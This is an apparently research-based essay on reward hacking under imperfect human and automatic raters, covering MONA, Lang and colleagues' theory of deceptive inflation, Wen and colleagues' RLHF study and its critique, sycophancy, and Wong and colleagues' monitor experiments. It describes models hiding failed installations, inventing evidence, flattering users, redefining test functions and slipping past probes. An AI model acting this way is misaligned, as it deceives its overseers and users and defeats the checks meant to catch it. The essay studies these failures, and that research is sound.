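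This is a serious problem for very ambitious uses of MONA, but the rater may not have to foresee as much as it implies. Lindner told Filan that he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent even though he would never have thought of it himself. A rater can sometimes recognise a sensible next step in the same way, without picturing the finished project.

### The partly informed rater

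Filan turned Ngo's argument into a more precise claim about which raters are dangerous. Suppose a system sets up an odd corporate structure that will later make large profits by shady means.

- A rater who doesn't foresee the profits has no reason to approve of the structure.
- A rater who foresees both the profits and the shady dealings disapproves.
- A rater who foresees the profits but not the shady dealings approves, and training reinforces the preparation for a hack.

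Learning more can therefore make a rater more dangerous, at least for a while, which counts against the usual assumption that better raters make training safer.

Lindner's original claim relies on raters who don't foresee the payoff. Google DeepMind gives the same explanation in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its plan for making advanced AI safe. In the coding task, a trivial test gets a lower score just because it looks less useful than one with better coverage. This works if the rater thinks only about the quality of the tests. A rater who asked how likely the program was to pass would be partly informed, and might prefer the trivial test.

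Lindner agreed with Filan's analysis but thought the dangerous combination was uncommon, because someone who can predict a result well usually has some idea of how it will come about. He struggled to think of convincing counterexamples, though he accepted that prediction markets were one. Farquhar and colleagues apply this to the loan task, where traders might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly bet on a high reward. The market price would rise, and a rater who relied on it would reward the hack without learning why the price had risen.

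Filan's other example was delegation. A system might set up a company, write a program or hire a person, and give it or them a target. The rater can correctly predict that the target will be reached without knowing how. A rule against delegating wouldn't help much, because it is hard to say what counts as delegating. Even talking to a friend can get someone else to pursue a goal. Lindner replied that a rater who approves a step because of such a prediction is rewarding the outcome early, which designers of approval have to avoid. He admitted he had no general method for avoiding it.

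Filan's argument is the stronger one. Managers often approve plans because they trust that the results will be good, with little idea of how their staff will achieve them. Partly informed raters may be rare in a grid world, but they are fairly normal in an office. Raters can reduce the risk by withholding approval until they understand how a step helps, though they will then reject some good plans.

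### What training finds step by step

Lindner's broader answer to Ngo was that the policies training is likely to find matter more than the policies that would score well. He conceded that a manipulative long-term planner could earn high approval at every step. But training starts from an existing model and makes small changes, each of which has to raise the score, so a model that isn't already planning to manipulate its rater has no obvious path to doing so.

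Filan wasn't sure, and made up a case where such a path exists. An AI system makes chemicals, and one of them happens to be mildly toxic in a way that makes people feel good. The rater imagines using it, predicts feeling a bit woozy and giving a thumbs up, and so gives a thumbs up now. A slightly more toxic chemical would then score slightly higher, and training could keep moving toward more toxic ones. Filan called the story very unrealistic. Lindner couldn't fault its logic and said it depended on how often such coincidences occur.

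Farquhar and colleagues tried to settle this mathematically and failed. They found a simple example that rules out even the natural assumption that a longer horizon always earns more reward. An agent chooses between two paths with three rewards each, similar to these figures that Lindner gave from memory:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1 | −10 | +100 | +91 |
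| Lower | −1 | +10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that considers only the first step takes the upper path and gets the best total by luck. An agent that considers two steps compares −9 with +9 and takes the lower path, which is terrible. An agent that considers all three steps takes the upper path. The accidental multi-step hacks that MONA's theorem cannot exclude depend on the same kind of luck.

Rough approval is safe only if steps that look good now rarely lead to a hack later. Filan suggested a model in which each reward is close to the one before it, so that the near future predicts the distant future better than the present does. Lindner preferred this to the team's own ideas, but the team had not found a set of assumptions that satisfied them. How often good-looking steps lead to hacks is an empirical question, and researchers have measured this only in small artificial tasks.

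### Judges who can be fooled

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, raised a simpler worry about using MONA for a general computer assistant. The judges would have to score each action by guessing whether it would help, without seeing its results. He asked whether training would just produce actions that look good to the judges but accomplish nothing.

Shah answered with the example of booking a table at a restaurant. An inattentive judge might approve when the assistant clicks on "Menu" instead of "Book". At the next step, the judge can see the menu page and the history of the task, and should approve of going back. The judge is unlikely to make the same mistake again right away, so the assistant would sometimes click on the wrong link but still book the table. Shah would also let the judge see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that opens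 after a click, since this prevents many silly mistakes and seems safe.

Caleb Biddulph, another member of the MONA team, added that judges of the final result can be fooled too. He thought it was clearly easier to win undeserved approval for the outcome of a weeks-long task than for a single step.

Shah's answer is convincing when a judge at least as capable as the assistant makes occasional mistakes. He was explicitly discussing fairly weak systems, and he took no position on whether the assistant would do better than one trained on outcomes. His answer doesn't cover a judge who makes the same mistake at every step, such as one who always approves of a confident progress report. Seeing the history wouldn't help this judge, because it would consist of more confident reports. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that a very powerful system could still exploit approval,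 though training on single steps leaves it much less room to.

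## Reward hacks that look good to human raters

Raters can approve of a reward hack because they can't see the evidence against it, or because they see the evidence and misread it. Showing them more evidence can fix the first problem, but the second means their instinct for noticing odd behavior has failed.

### The robot claw

The classic case of missing evidence is a robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the training, an early form of RLHF in which a person compared pairs of short video clips. The program mostly selected pairs for which its prediction of the better clip was uncertain.

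On some tasks this worked very well. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour to make. OpenAI thought this backflip was more elegant than the one its researchers got by spending two hours writing a reward function by hand. Rough judgement works well for backflips because almost anyone can see which of two attempts is better.

Dharna and colleagues note that people rating a grasping task saw the scene from only one camera. The program earned good ratings by placing the claw between the camera and the object, without learning the fine control that real grasping needs.

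OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to estimate. This suggests that the raters' judgement was probably adequate and they only needed a better picture. But the designers had to discover the trick before they could fix it, and the ratings would not have revealed it. OpenAI does not report how often the trick fooled raters.

### A theory of raters who see only part of the work

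Much of what a modern AI assistant does is also hidden from the people who rate it. A person who gives ChatGPT a thumbs up usually hasn't seen the web pages it read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF teaches in such cases.

Let s be everything that happened during a task, G(s) its true value to the rater, and O(s) the part the rater sees. The rater considers every sequence of events s′ that might lie behind O(s), gives each a probability B(s′ | O(s)), and judges the average:

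G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

This rater knows they haven't seen everything, cares about what really happened, and chooses between outputs according to the Bradley-Terry model. The problem is that the training procedure treats the choices as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited data, it learns G_obs instead of G. It then favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, although the rater would want the highest average G, written J.

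For any sequence of events, the rater's overestimate is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and their underestimate is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, each in comparison with the truly best policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy increases the average overestimate and gets a higher J_obs.
- **Overjustification:** the policy reduces the average underestimate but has a lower true value J.

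A policy shows deceptive inflation if it scores well by creating false beliefs, whether or not it intends to deceive. Overjustification is less obviously a problem, because correcting someone's low opinion sounds harmless. The paper's example is a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. If the student instead spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser is better informed but the hour is largely wasted.

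Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF picks the wrong policy. More exactly, suppose that the same events always look the same to the rater, that the policy with the highest J_obs is not truly the best, and that the truly best policy does not have the highest J_obs. The core of the argument is one line:

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

Moving from the truly best policy to the one RLHF selects raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side increases. The right side must increase too, which can happen only if overestimates increase or underestimates decrease. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, which trains on human choices without a separate reward model.

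### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The driver is worth 1 point to the rater. Installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can run the CUDA installation with error messages switched off, so that a failure doesn't show in the log. The rater dislikes a hidden failure 1 point more than a visible one.

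If the log mentions only the driver, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install CUDA. Let q be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure.

| What happened | What the log contains | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both installations worked | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed openly | Driver success, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
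| CUDA failed and the assistant hid it | Driver success | −5 | 1 − 6q |
| The assistant never tried CUDA | Driver success | 1 | 1 − 6q |

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and q is 0.5. A hidden failure then looks like −2 to the rater, which is better than the −4 for an open failure. An assistant that hides its failures appears to average 4.5, compared with 3.5 for an honest one, so training teaches the assistant to hide failures even though the true average for doing so is only 3.0.

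To prevent this, the rater would have to score the hidden failure below −4, which requires q to be above 5/6, or about 83%. A rater who is 80% sure that a quiet log conceals a failure would still reward the concealment.

Rough judgement doesn't suppress the hack in this example. The rater finds the log suspicious and scores it much lower than they would if it seemed innocent, but still higher than the honest alternative, which is a failure the rater can see in full. Lindner's argument compares a strange-looking hack with honest work that looks decent. When honest work often fails, the rater may instead be comparing a hack they only suspect with a failure they are sure of.

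One response is for raters to treat concealment as much more serious. If they subtract an extra r points for a hidden failure, the suspicion needed to discourage hiding is 5/(5 + r). It falls to 50% at r = 5 and to 20% at r = 20. A rater with only a faint sense that something is missing can therefore discourage hiding if they think it is very bad.

But a suspicious rater also penalises innocent behaviour. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver, for a value of 1. A rater with q = 0.9 values the resulting log at −4.4. An open attempt at CUDA averages −2.5, so the assistant learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything, which is called overjustification. With a more trusting rater, the assistant learns to hide failures again. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but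 below one in three, no level of suspicion leads to the right behaviour.

These results are theoretical, and the simulations use an equation in place of a human rater. They also assume that the rater's beliefs stay fixed. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if the rater knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, because the rater would then know how often a quiet log hides a failure. Real people fall between these two cases. Someone who catches the assistant hiding a failure will judge the next quiet log differently, but a reward model trained on that person's earlier ratings won't reflect the change.

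### People judging models before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train two language models with about 7 billion parameters, and asked people to judge answers from before and after this training.

In one task, the model answered questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). It had to choose between two possible answers and argue for its choice. The raters were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had access to the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs to solve difficult algorithmic problems. The raters were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers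 used 250 questions for each task.

The researchers took some care over the raters. They hired 45 people for the question-answering task and dropped 10 after a trial, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. For the programming task, they first hired 20 programmers and dropped half of them for cheating or carelessness. They paid raters more for correct judgements. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

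The training reward came from automated scoring, not from these people. For question answering, Wen and colleagues used two reward models in separate runs. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters by giving a reward of 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise. They based this rule on a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

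This crude rule imitated human judgement well. Its correlation with human judgement was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two human raters, 0.63. The correlation between human judgement and actual correctness was only 0.49. So even without hacking, the raters had a measurable bias, because their verdicts followed the easy tests more closely than actual correctness.

| Task and training reward | Outputs accepted as correct | Raters' error rate | Wrongful approval rate |
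|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues measured the wrongful approval rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

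The raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. With the task-specific reward model, the share of wrong answers they approved rose by 24.1 points. About half the answers were wrong, so this alone should have raised overall acceptance by about 12 points. It rose by only 6, so the raters must have accepted fewer of the right answers.

The raters' final error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. Rad and colleagues define J as the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. If half the answers are right, J equals 1 minus twice the error rate, which gives a fall from about +0.14 to −0.17. The raters had rough judgement about the original model's answers, meaning they did better than chance, but lost it on the trained model's answers. Raters' accuracy on a model's outputs before training is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy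 afterwards.

Laziness doesn't seem to explain why raters did worse on the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the questions for both versions of the model. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters did worse on the trained model, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

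Training made the models' mistakes harder to spot. Their arguments were more consistent and used more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Their programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the simple tests that raters wrote. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the imperfect reward, and a control experiment supports them. When they rewarded the models for true correctness instead, correctness improved and raters' approvals of incorrect outputs rose much less.

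Reading the whole passage in three minutes would require well over 1,000 words a minute, several times the speed at which most people read. The raters could look for the relevant part, but in effect they could not see much of the evidence. The programming task is a better test of misjudgement, because those raters could see the whole program, run it and spend ten minutes on it.

### The dispute over the experiment

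Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally planned to extend this work. They reproduced the training result for question answering with the general reward model, but noticed that each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. They then found two serious problems in the code.

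First, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so it couldn't check whether the argument was true. Second, the model in training received only the opening of the passage, because the code cut the input to about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of them as not containing enough information to settle the question. Since the model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, there was almost nothing for the model to learn except how to sound convincing.

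Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full passage available to both models. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, that could read longer texts. They also had the new model reason before answering, whereas the original model had answered first and argued afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

The original team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the same critique. They said cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to avoid it even if the largest laboratories can. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues answered that the original paper had not mentioned this. They added that judges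 in the earlier research it followed had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

The reply is reasonable about the reward model, since a person with three minutes and a 5,000-token passage is not much better informed than a reward model with no passage. It is much less convincing about the model in training. If that model can't find the right answer, it can hardly do the task honestly, and the experiment can't show whether training would have made it persuasive rather than honest if it could have been either. The rerun suggests that it would not have, at least here. Once both models could see the evidence, the model in training learned to answer correctly from a reward model trained on ordinary people's preferences, which are certainly rough.

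That makes the rerun one of the more encouraging results for rough judgement, although Chandna and colleagues don't present it that way. But it covers only one reward model and one task. They also did not repeat the part of the study with human raters, so nobody checked whether people had become more likely to accept the many wrong answers that a 72% accurate model still gives.

Another of their results is harder to interpret. They reintroduced the gaps in information but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but didn't fall as the reward rose, so by their definition there was no reward hacking. This conflicts with their statement that the hacking was "entirely due to" the missing information, since the same gaps did not produce it with a different model and prompts. Their definition may also be too narrow. Wen and colleagues' main finding was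 that people accepted more answers while correctness stayed flat. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance could still be getting more persuasive, and testing that would require human raters.

The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the training code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not rerun the training, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect. Wrongful approvals in that task rose from 29.6% to 47.9% among people who could run the code. The main weakness is that there were only ten of them, and the increase in their errors was barely significant by the usual standard (p = 0.049).

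Both sides accept that training on human ratings can reward a model for misleading people, but they disagree about how often this happens in normal practice. Both used small models that are far behind those of 2026. A stronger model could earn good ratings with less bluffing, but its remaining mistakes would probably be harder for a student with ten minutes to find.

### Flattery and feedback from users

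Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth, can win people over even when they can see the whole answer.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a study of this by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. They analysed human preferences that Anthropic had used to train models, and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs. Optimising a model against reward models trained on human preferences sometimes made it less truthful and more agreeable. The raters' preference for agreement is a systematic error that a policy can easily exploit, since the user's message often reveals what they believe.

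Besides favoring agreement, people have approved flawed answers for being assertive or long, according to separate studies cited by Wen and colleagues. In another study they cite, a model trained on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, wrote longer answers of lower quality.

Even a slight bias like this can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an honest one 55% of the time, which again means the flattering answer scores about 0.2 higher. If training uses a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.05, a difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds of flattery by about 55. A model that flattered its users in 10% of answers before training would do so in about 86% afterwards.

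Raters who are right about most features of an answer can still teach a model to flatter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how biased preferences skew the reward and so change the model's behaviour. Training amplifies a weak preference for honest work in the same way, which makes Lindner's argument attractive.

Finished models show a lot of sycophancy. *Hofstadter-Mobius Loops* lists a study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, and another in which models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented. These studies tested models rather than raters, so they don't show how much of the sycophancy came from human ratings. A model trained to follow instructions might comply with a foolish request even if no rater had ever rewarded flattery.

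Ratings from users are probably riskier than those from hired raters. Chandna and colleagues consider the difference important and say that optimising for user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people. The GPT-4o update, which added users' thumbs-up ratings to the reward, fits this description.

Several things could explain the difference. Users often don't know the answer to the question they asked, and many ask about their own plans and opinions, so they enjoy agreement more than a stranger would. They usually rate a response before trying its advice. Unlike the raters in Wen and colleagues' study, they aren't paid more for being right. Users also see only part of what the system did, so the problems Lang and colleagues describe apply to them too. For example, a user may like a summary of ten web pages because it sounds confident, without knowing whether the pages support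 it.

Hired raters know less than users about what the users needed. A programmer who asks for help with a familiar project may spot a bad suggestion that a hired rater would miss. User feedback is therefore probably most useful when people can quickly try the result, and least useful when the response offers praise, reassurance or advice about the distant future.

### Which of these hacks would have looked weird?

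From the camera's position, the claw appeared to make an ordinary grasp, but a side view would have shown it closing on nothing.

An experienced programmer might have found the quiet installation log slightly odd, since the task included CUDA and CUDA doesn't appear in the log. The numbers show that such slight suspicion isn't enough to suppress the hack. A rater who also saw the commands would have a better chance of catching it, but switching off error messages is common in ordinary scripts, and many programmers wouldn't find it suspicious.

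Flattery would have seemed normal to nearly everyone who received it.

In question answering, the weird answers came from the model before RLHF. Some of its arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and some of its evidence was irrelevant or made no sense. Raters noticed these problems. They were less common after training, so a rater who judged answers by how weird they seemed would have seen steady improvement, even though the answers were no more likely to be correct.

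The programs are the most interesting case because they did look different, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that make code easier to follow. The raters had trouble reading them, so they wrote tests, which the model had in effect been trained to pass, and accepted the programs when the tests passed.

The programmers might have done better to act directly on their unease. Wen and colleagues asked them whether each program was correct, not whether anything about it seemed off. Lindner's imagined rater gives no credit for a step they don't understand. A rule like that would have penalized many of these programs, but also correct solutions that are complicated for good reasons, which are common in competitive programming. It would be simple to test the rule by giving one group of programmers the original question, asking another group to mark down any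 code they can't follow, and comparing how many wrong and right programs each group accepts.

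## Experiments with imperfect automatic raters

Wen and colleagues measured how well people judged a model before and after training. Repeating such an experiment under dozens of conditions would be too slow and expensive with human raters. Automatic raters can score every output, and researchers can measure the raters' errors or choose them in advance. Wong and colleagues, whose coding rewards supplied the earlier break-even figures, used automatic raters in 670 training runs to test whether a rater that starts out accurate stays useful once a model trains against it.

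### Three tasks with a loophole

Every run trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 requests. The researchers repeated each setting with ten random seeds. They never told the model to cheat or gave it examples of cheating.

In the coding task, the model can redefine the function that tests its program. In the medical task, it answers a patient's question. The patient ends the question by suggesting an answer, which is right half the time. The model earns 1.0 if its answer agrees with a physician's and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient's. The half credit simulates a rater who cares most about correctness but is also swayed by agreement with the patient.

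This simulated rater always scores a right answer above a flattering wrong one, but training on its scores still teaches a model to flatter. A model that agrees with every patient scores 0.75 on average. A model that ignores the patients' suggestions would have to answer three-quarters of the questions correctly to match that, and Qwen3-4B initially answered about a quarter correctly. Training also made phrases such as "You're absolutely right" more common, although nothing rewarded them directly.

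In the last task, the model writes one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The score combines the number of checkable claims, the share of them that are true and the quality of the writing. The loophole is that the number of claims counts double. With nothing to discourage hacking, the model padded its biographies with invented details. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, and the share of claims that checked out fell from 23% to 11%.

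Language models did much of the scoring in the medical and biography tasks. People only checked samples of the models' verdicts, agreeing with 96% of 50 medical verdicts and 88.5% of the fact checks in 25 biographies. Training used no human ratings, so these results all concern automatic raters.

On top of each task's reward, the researchers added a separate rater that looked for hacks and usually imposed a penalty when it found one. They compared three kinds:

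- Simulated raters started from the true labels and flipped some of them at random, for an accuracy of 90%, 70% or 50%.
- Probes read the trained model's internal activity.
- Model raters read its answers. The main one was Qwen3 235B.

The model raters' instructions described reward hacking in general and warned against trusting a model's explanations, but did not mention the loophole. These raters were therefore better prepared than the rater in Lindner's argument, who doesn't know that a hack is happening.

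### Random errors and patterned errors

The probe and the main model rater did little to prevent reward hacking in the coding task. Most runs with either rater counted as hacking. Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the answers degenerated until the model solved less than half as many problems as at the start.

The simulated raters with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and improved honest performance at least as well as realistic raters of equal or higher accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the randomness of the simulated errors, which left the model no pattern to learn.

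The result for the 70% rater needs checking against the break-even point before it counts as evidence in favour of rough judgement. The table uses the detection and false alarm rates from before training, with the same penalty (3.0) and honest solve rate (35%) as the earlier calculation.

| Rater | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
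| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Simulated, 50% accurate | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

With the 70% rater, the expected reward for a hack is more than twice that for honest work. Honest work would have the higher expected reward only on problems that the model solves more than 60% of the time, so this rater should fail to suppress hacking on most of the standard problems. The 70% rater only had to match realistic raters that let most runs hack, so the experiment doesn't contradict this prediction or show that 70% accuracy is enough. Wong and colleagues also report that performance after training rose with the accuracy of the simulated rater, as the expected rewards predict.

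The results show how much harm patterned errors do. The simulated 70% rater leaves hacking and honest work almost equally rewarded, so Qwen3 235B should have done far better on these averages, but in practice Qwen3 235B did no better. The table shows Qwen3 235B's rates before training, and those rates changed during training.

### Accuracy before training

In the first three runs with Qwen3 235B as the rater, its accuracy fell by 43%. When the researchers gave the same outputs to three other model raters that had played no part in the training, their accuracy also fell, by between 30% and 34%. This suggests that a second model rater may not reliably catch the first one's mistakes. The researchers suggest that the raters may share weaknesses, but say that stronger raters or better instructions might have avoided the problem.

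The clearest evidence that early accuracy predicts little is a comparison of Qwen3 235B with GLM 5.1, a more capable model. Before training, they were practically identical:

| | Qwen3 235B | GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 85.7% | 85.2% |
| Detection rate before training | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| False alarm rate before training | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Problems solved honestly by the trained model | 12.7% | 19.4% |

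A developer choosing between these two raters on a standard accuracy test would have had no reason to prefer GLM 5.1. More capable raters generally lost less accuracy during training, but the comparison included only four models. Letting the raters reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

The probe for the biography task had the same problem. It detected 68% of hacks in a test before training but only about 30% as hacking began to spread during training.

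A rater can also get worse unnoticed when the model isn't hacking. In one coding run with a very suspicious probe, the model never hacked, so the run looked like a success. But when the researchers later tested the probe on known hacks, its detection rate had dropped from 89% to 48%. If the model had discovered the loophole later, the probe would have missed about half of the hacks. Retesting the rater during training is therefore as important as testing the model.

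Some probes were much more robust. Wong and colleagues trained one on hacks from three earlier runs, then repeated those runs with the probe, and the model hacked in none of them. The probe also suppressed hacking in runs with new seeds. But training it required letting a model hack first and labelling the results, which is very different from relying on a rater who merely senses that something is odd.

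### Penalties that were too weak or too strong

Lindner's argument requires only that raters give hacks a slightly lower score. In the coding task, this would not have helped even if the rater were perfect. With a penalty of 1.5, a hack that the rater always detected would still earn 2.0, compared with 1.55 for honest work.

The researchers tried penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for a correct program, and varied how easily the raters flagged an answer. Light, infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking. Hacking still earned enough reward despite the occasional penalty, so the model didn't need to fool the rater. Across settings, hacking was less common when the rater's penalties made up a larger part of the total reward (a correlation of −0.65).

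The heaviest penalties caused a different failure, in which the model stopped giving correct answers. This happened in 40% of the runs in one setting, where the penalty could reach 6.0 and rose in proportion to the probe's suspicion score, so nearly every answer lost some reward. The average penalty had come close to the reward for solving a problem, so the model could gain more by not looking suspicious than by writing a program that worked. Overall, only 12 of the 670 runs collapsed this way, and two of those had nothing to do with a rater.

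Human raters could cause something similar if they took points off every answer that made them slightly uneasy. A clear penalty for only the worst cases would preserve more of the reward for good work. But Wong and colleagues recommend raters that detect most hacks, even if they raise many false alarms, so penalizing only the worst cases is also risky.

### Discarding hacks without penalising them

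A developer who doesn't trust a rater enough to impose penalties could instead leave the flagged answers out of training, which the researchers call screening. When they tried this with perfect labels, so that no successful hack could influence the model, hacking still emerged in four of ten runs.

The labels explain this, because they marked an answer as a hack only if it replaced the test function and its program didn't work. Some answers replaced the function even though their programs were correct. Training kept rewarding those answers, so the model learned to replace the function routinely, and it was never penalised for doing so when its program was wrong.

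Here a rater with a rough sense of what looks odd might do better than perfect labels. Replacing the function that tests your own program looks strange whether or not the program works. A rater who marked it down every time would have penalised the habit from the start, including the harmless cases that the perfect labels let through. Nobody has tested this with people, but the example supports Lindner's idea that a rater can discourage a hack without knowing whether it succeeded.

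Screening is also weaker than scoring a puzzling answer zero. A zero still counts against the answer when others in its group score higher, but screening removes the answer from the comparison, so the model learns nothing from it.

### Easier problems

Even when no rater was looking for hacks, the model hacked less often on easier problems. Without such a rater, it hacked in all ten runs on the standard set of hard coding problems and in 60% of runs on the easiest set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the training on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the results, so the easier problems had not just postponed the hacking.

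This is a little surprising, because without a penalty a successful hack always earns at least as much as an honest answer. If rewards alone decided the outcome, every run should eventually hack. The explanation is probably that when a hack first appears, GRPO reinforces it less if honest answers to the same problem also succeed. Suppose that one of 16 answers to a hard problem is a hack and the other 15 fail. GRPO gives the hack a relative score of about 3.9. On an easier problem, 8 of the 15 honest answers might succeed, and the hack and those eight answers would each get only about 0.9. Training still reinforces the hack, but much less, and it also reinforces honest work.

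Easier problems also helped when a probe or model rater was present. Even among the runs that hacked, training on the easy set left the model about 4 percentage points better at solving the test problems honestly.

This is useful for rough raters because choosing problems doesn't require anyone to recognise a hack. But six in ten runs still hacked, and a developer who wants a model to solve harder problems can't train only on easy ones.

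### Gains from better designs

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They made the raters quicker to flag an answer and replaced some hard requests with easier ones. They also used a more capable model rater and used probes to discard answers instead of penalising them.

| Task and rater | Change in hacking with the original design | Change in hacking with the improved design |
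|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, model rater | some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Medical chat, probe | no reduction | −22.4 points |
| Biographies, model rater | no reduction | −86.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | no reduction | −9 points |

The changes are relative to training without any such rater. In medical chat, they reduced flattery to the level of a model trained without the reward for agreement. In the biographies, the improved model rater removed the hacking, which required both the lower threshold and the more capable model.

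In medical chat, the improved probe detected 75% of hacks but also flagged 48% of honest answers. At the original threshold, it had detected only 18% of hacks and flagged 10% of honest answers. The improved probe therefore separated the two much better, with a gap of 27 percentage points instead of 8, even though it made more false accusations. This suggests that a person who wrongly flagged about half of all honest answers as flattery could still be useful in this kind of training, despite seeming very bad at the job.

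The researchers set some of the thresholds using labelled examples from the tasks themselves. This is reasonable for a developer to do, but it means somebody already knew what the hack looked like.

Despite these gains, Wong and colleagues conclude that no method "fully mitigated reward hacking without impacting performance". In the biographies, training with the best model rater raised the share of facts that checked out from 23% to 32%, while training without the loophole raised it to 49%. So the rater prevented the hack but did not recover all of the improvement that a better reward would have produced. The medical model rater came closest to doing so, with no measurable effect on performance. Some flattery remained, however, because the model flattered patients before training began and removing the loophole did not stop it completely.

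### Other models and other raters

All of these results come from one small model, so they may not hold for others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which covers about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, reports that Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for hacks. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalised hacking to new exploits much more readily. Qwen3-4B still hacked in every unmonitored run on the hard coding problems, so how readily it hacks evidently depends on the task. A model that generalises hacking more easily could be harder for the same raters to control.

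Bigger models may hack less, but this doesn't solve the problem. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes to answer questions about images and refuse the risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A separate language model judged that 42.6% of the smallest model's answers were hacks, compared with 18.3% for a model 16 times as large. Even the larger model gave worse answers than before RL in more than half of the comparisons.

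The same study shows that giving a rater more to check can increase hacking. Adding a reward for matching the reference answer reduced the smallest model's hacking rate to 25.5%. Adding a check for words describing the image then raised the rate to 27.7% overall, and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous questions. In a different task with charts, Yao and colleagues reduced hacking by using a language model to judge whether the answer matched the image. A crude extra check gives the model one more thing to exploit, which a check that responds to meaning may avoid.

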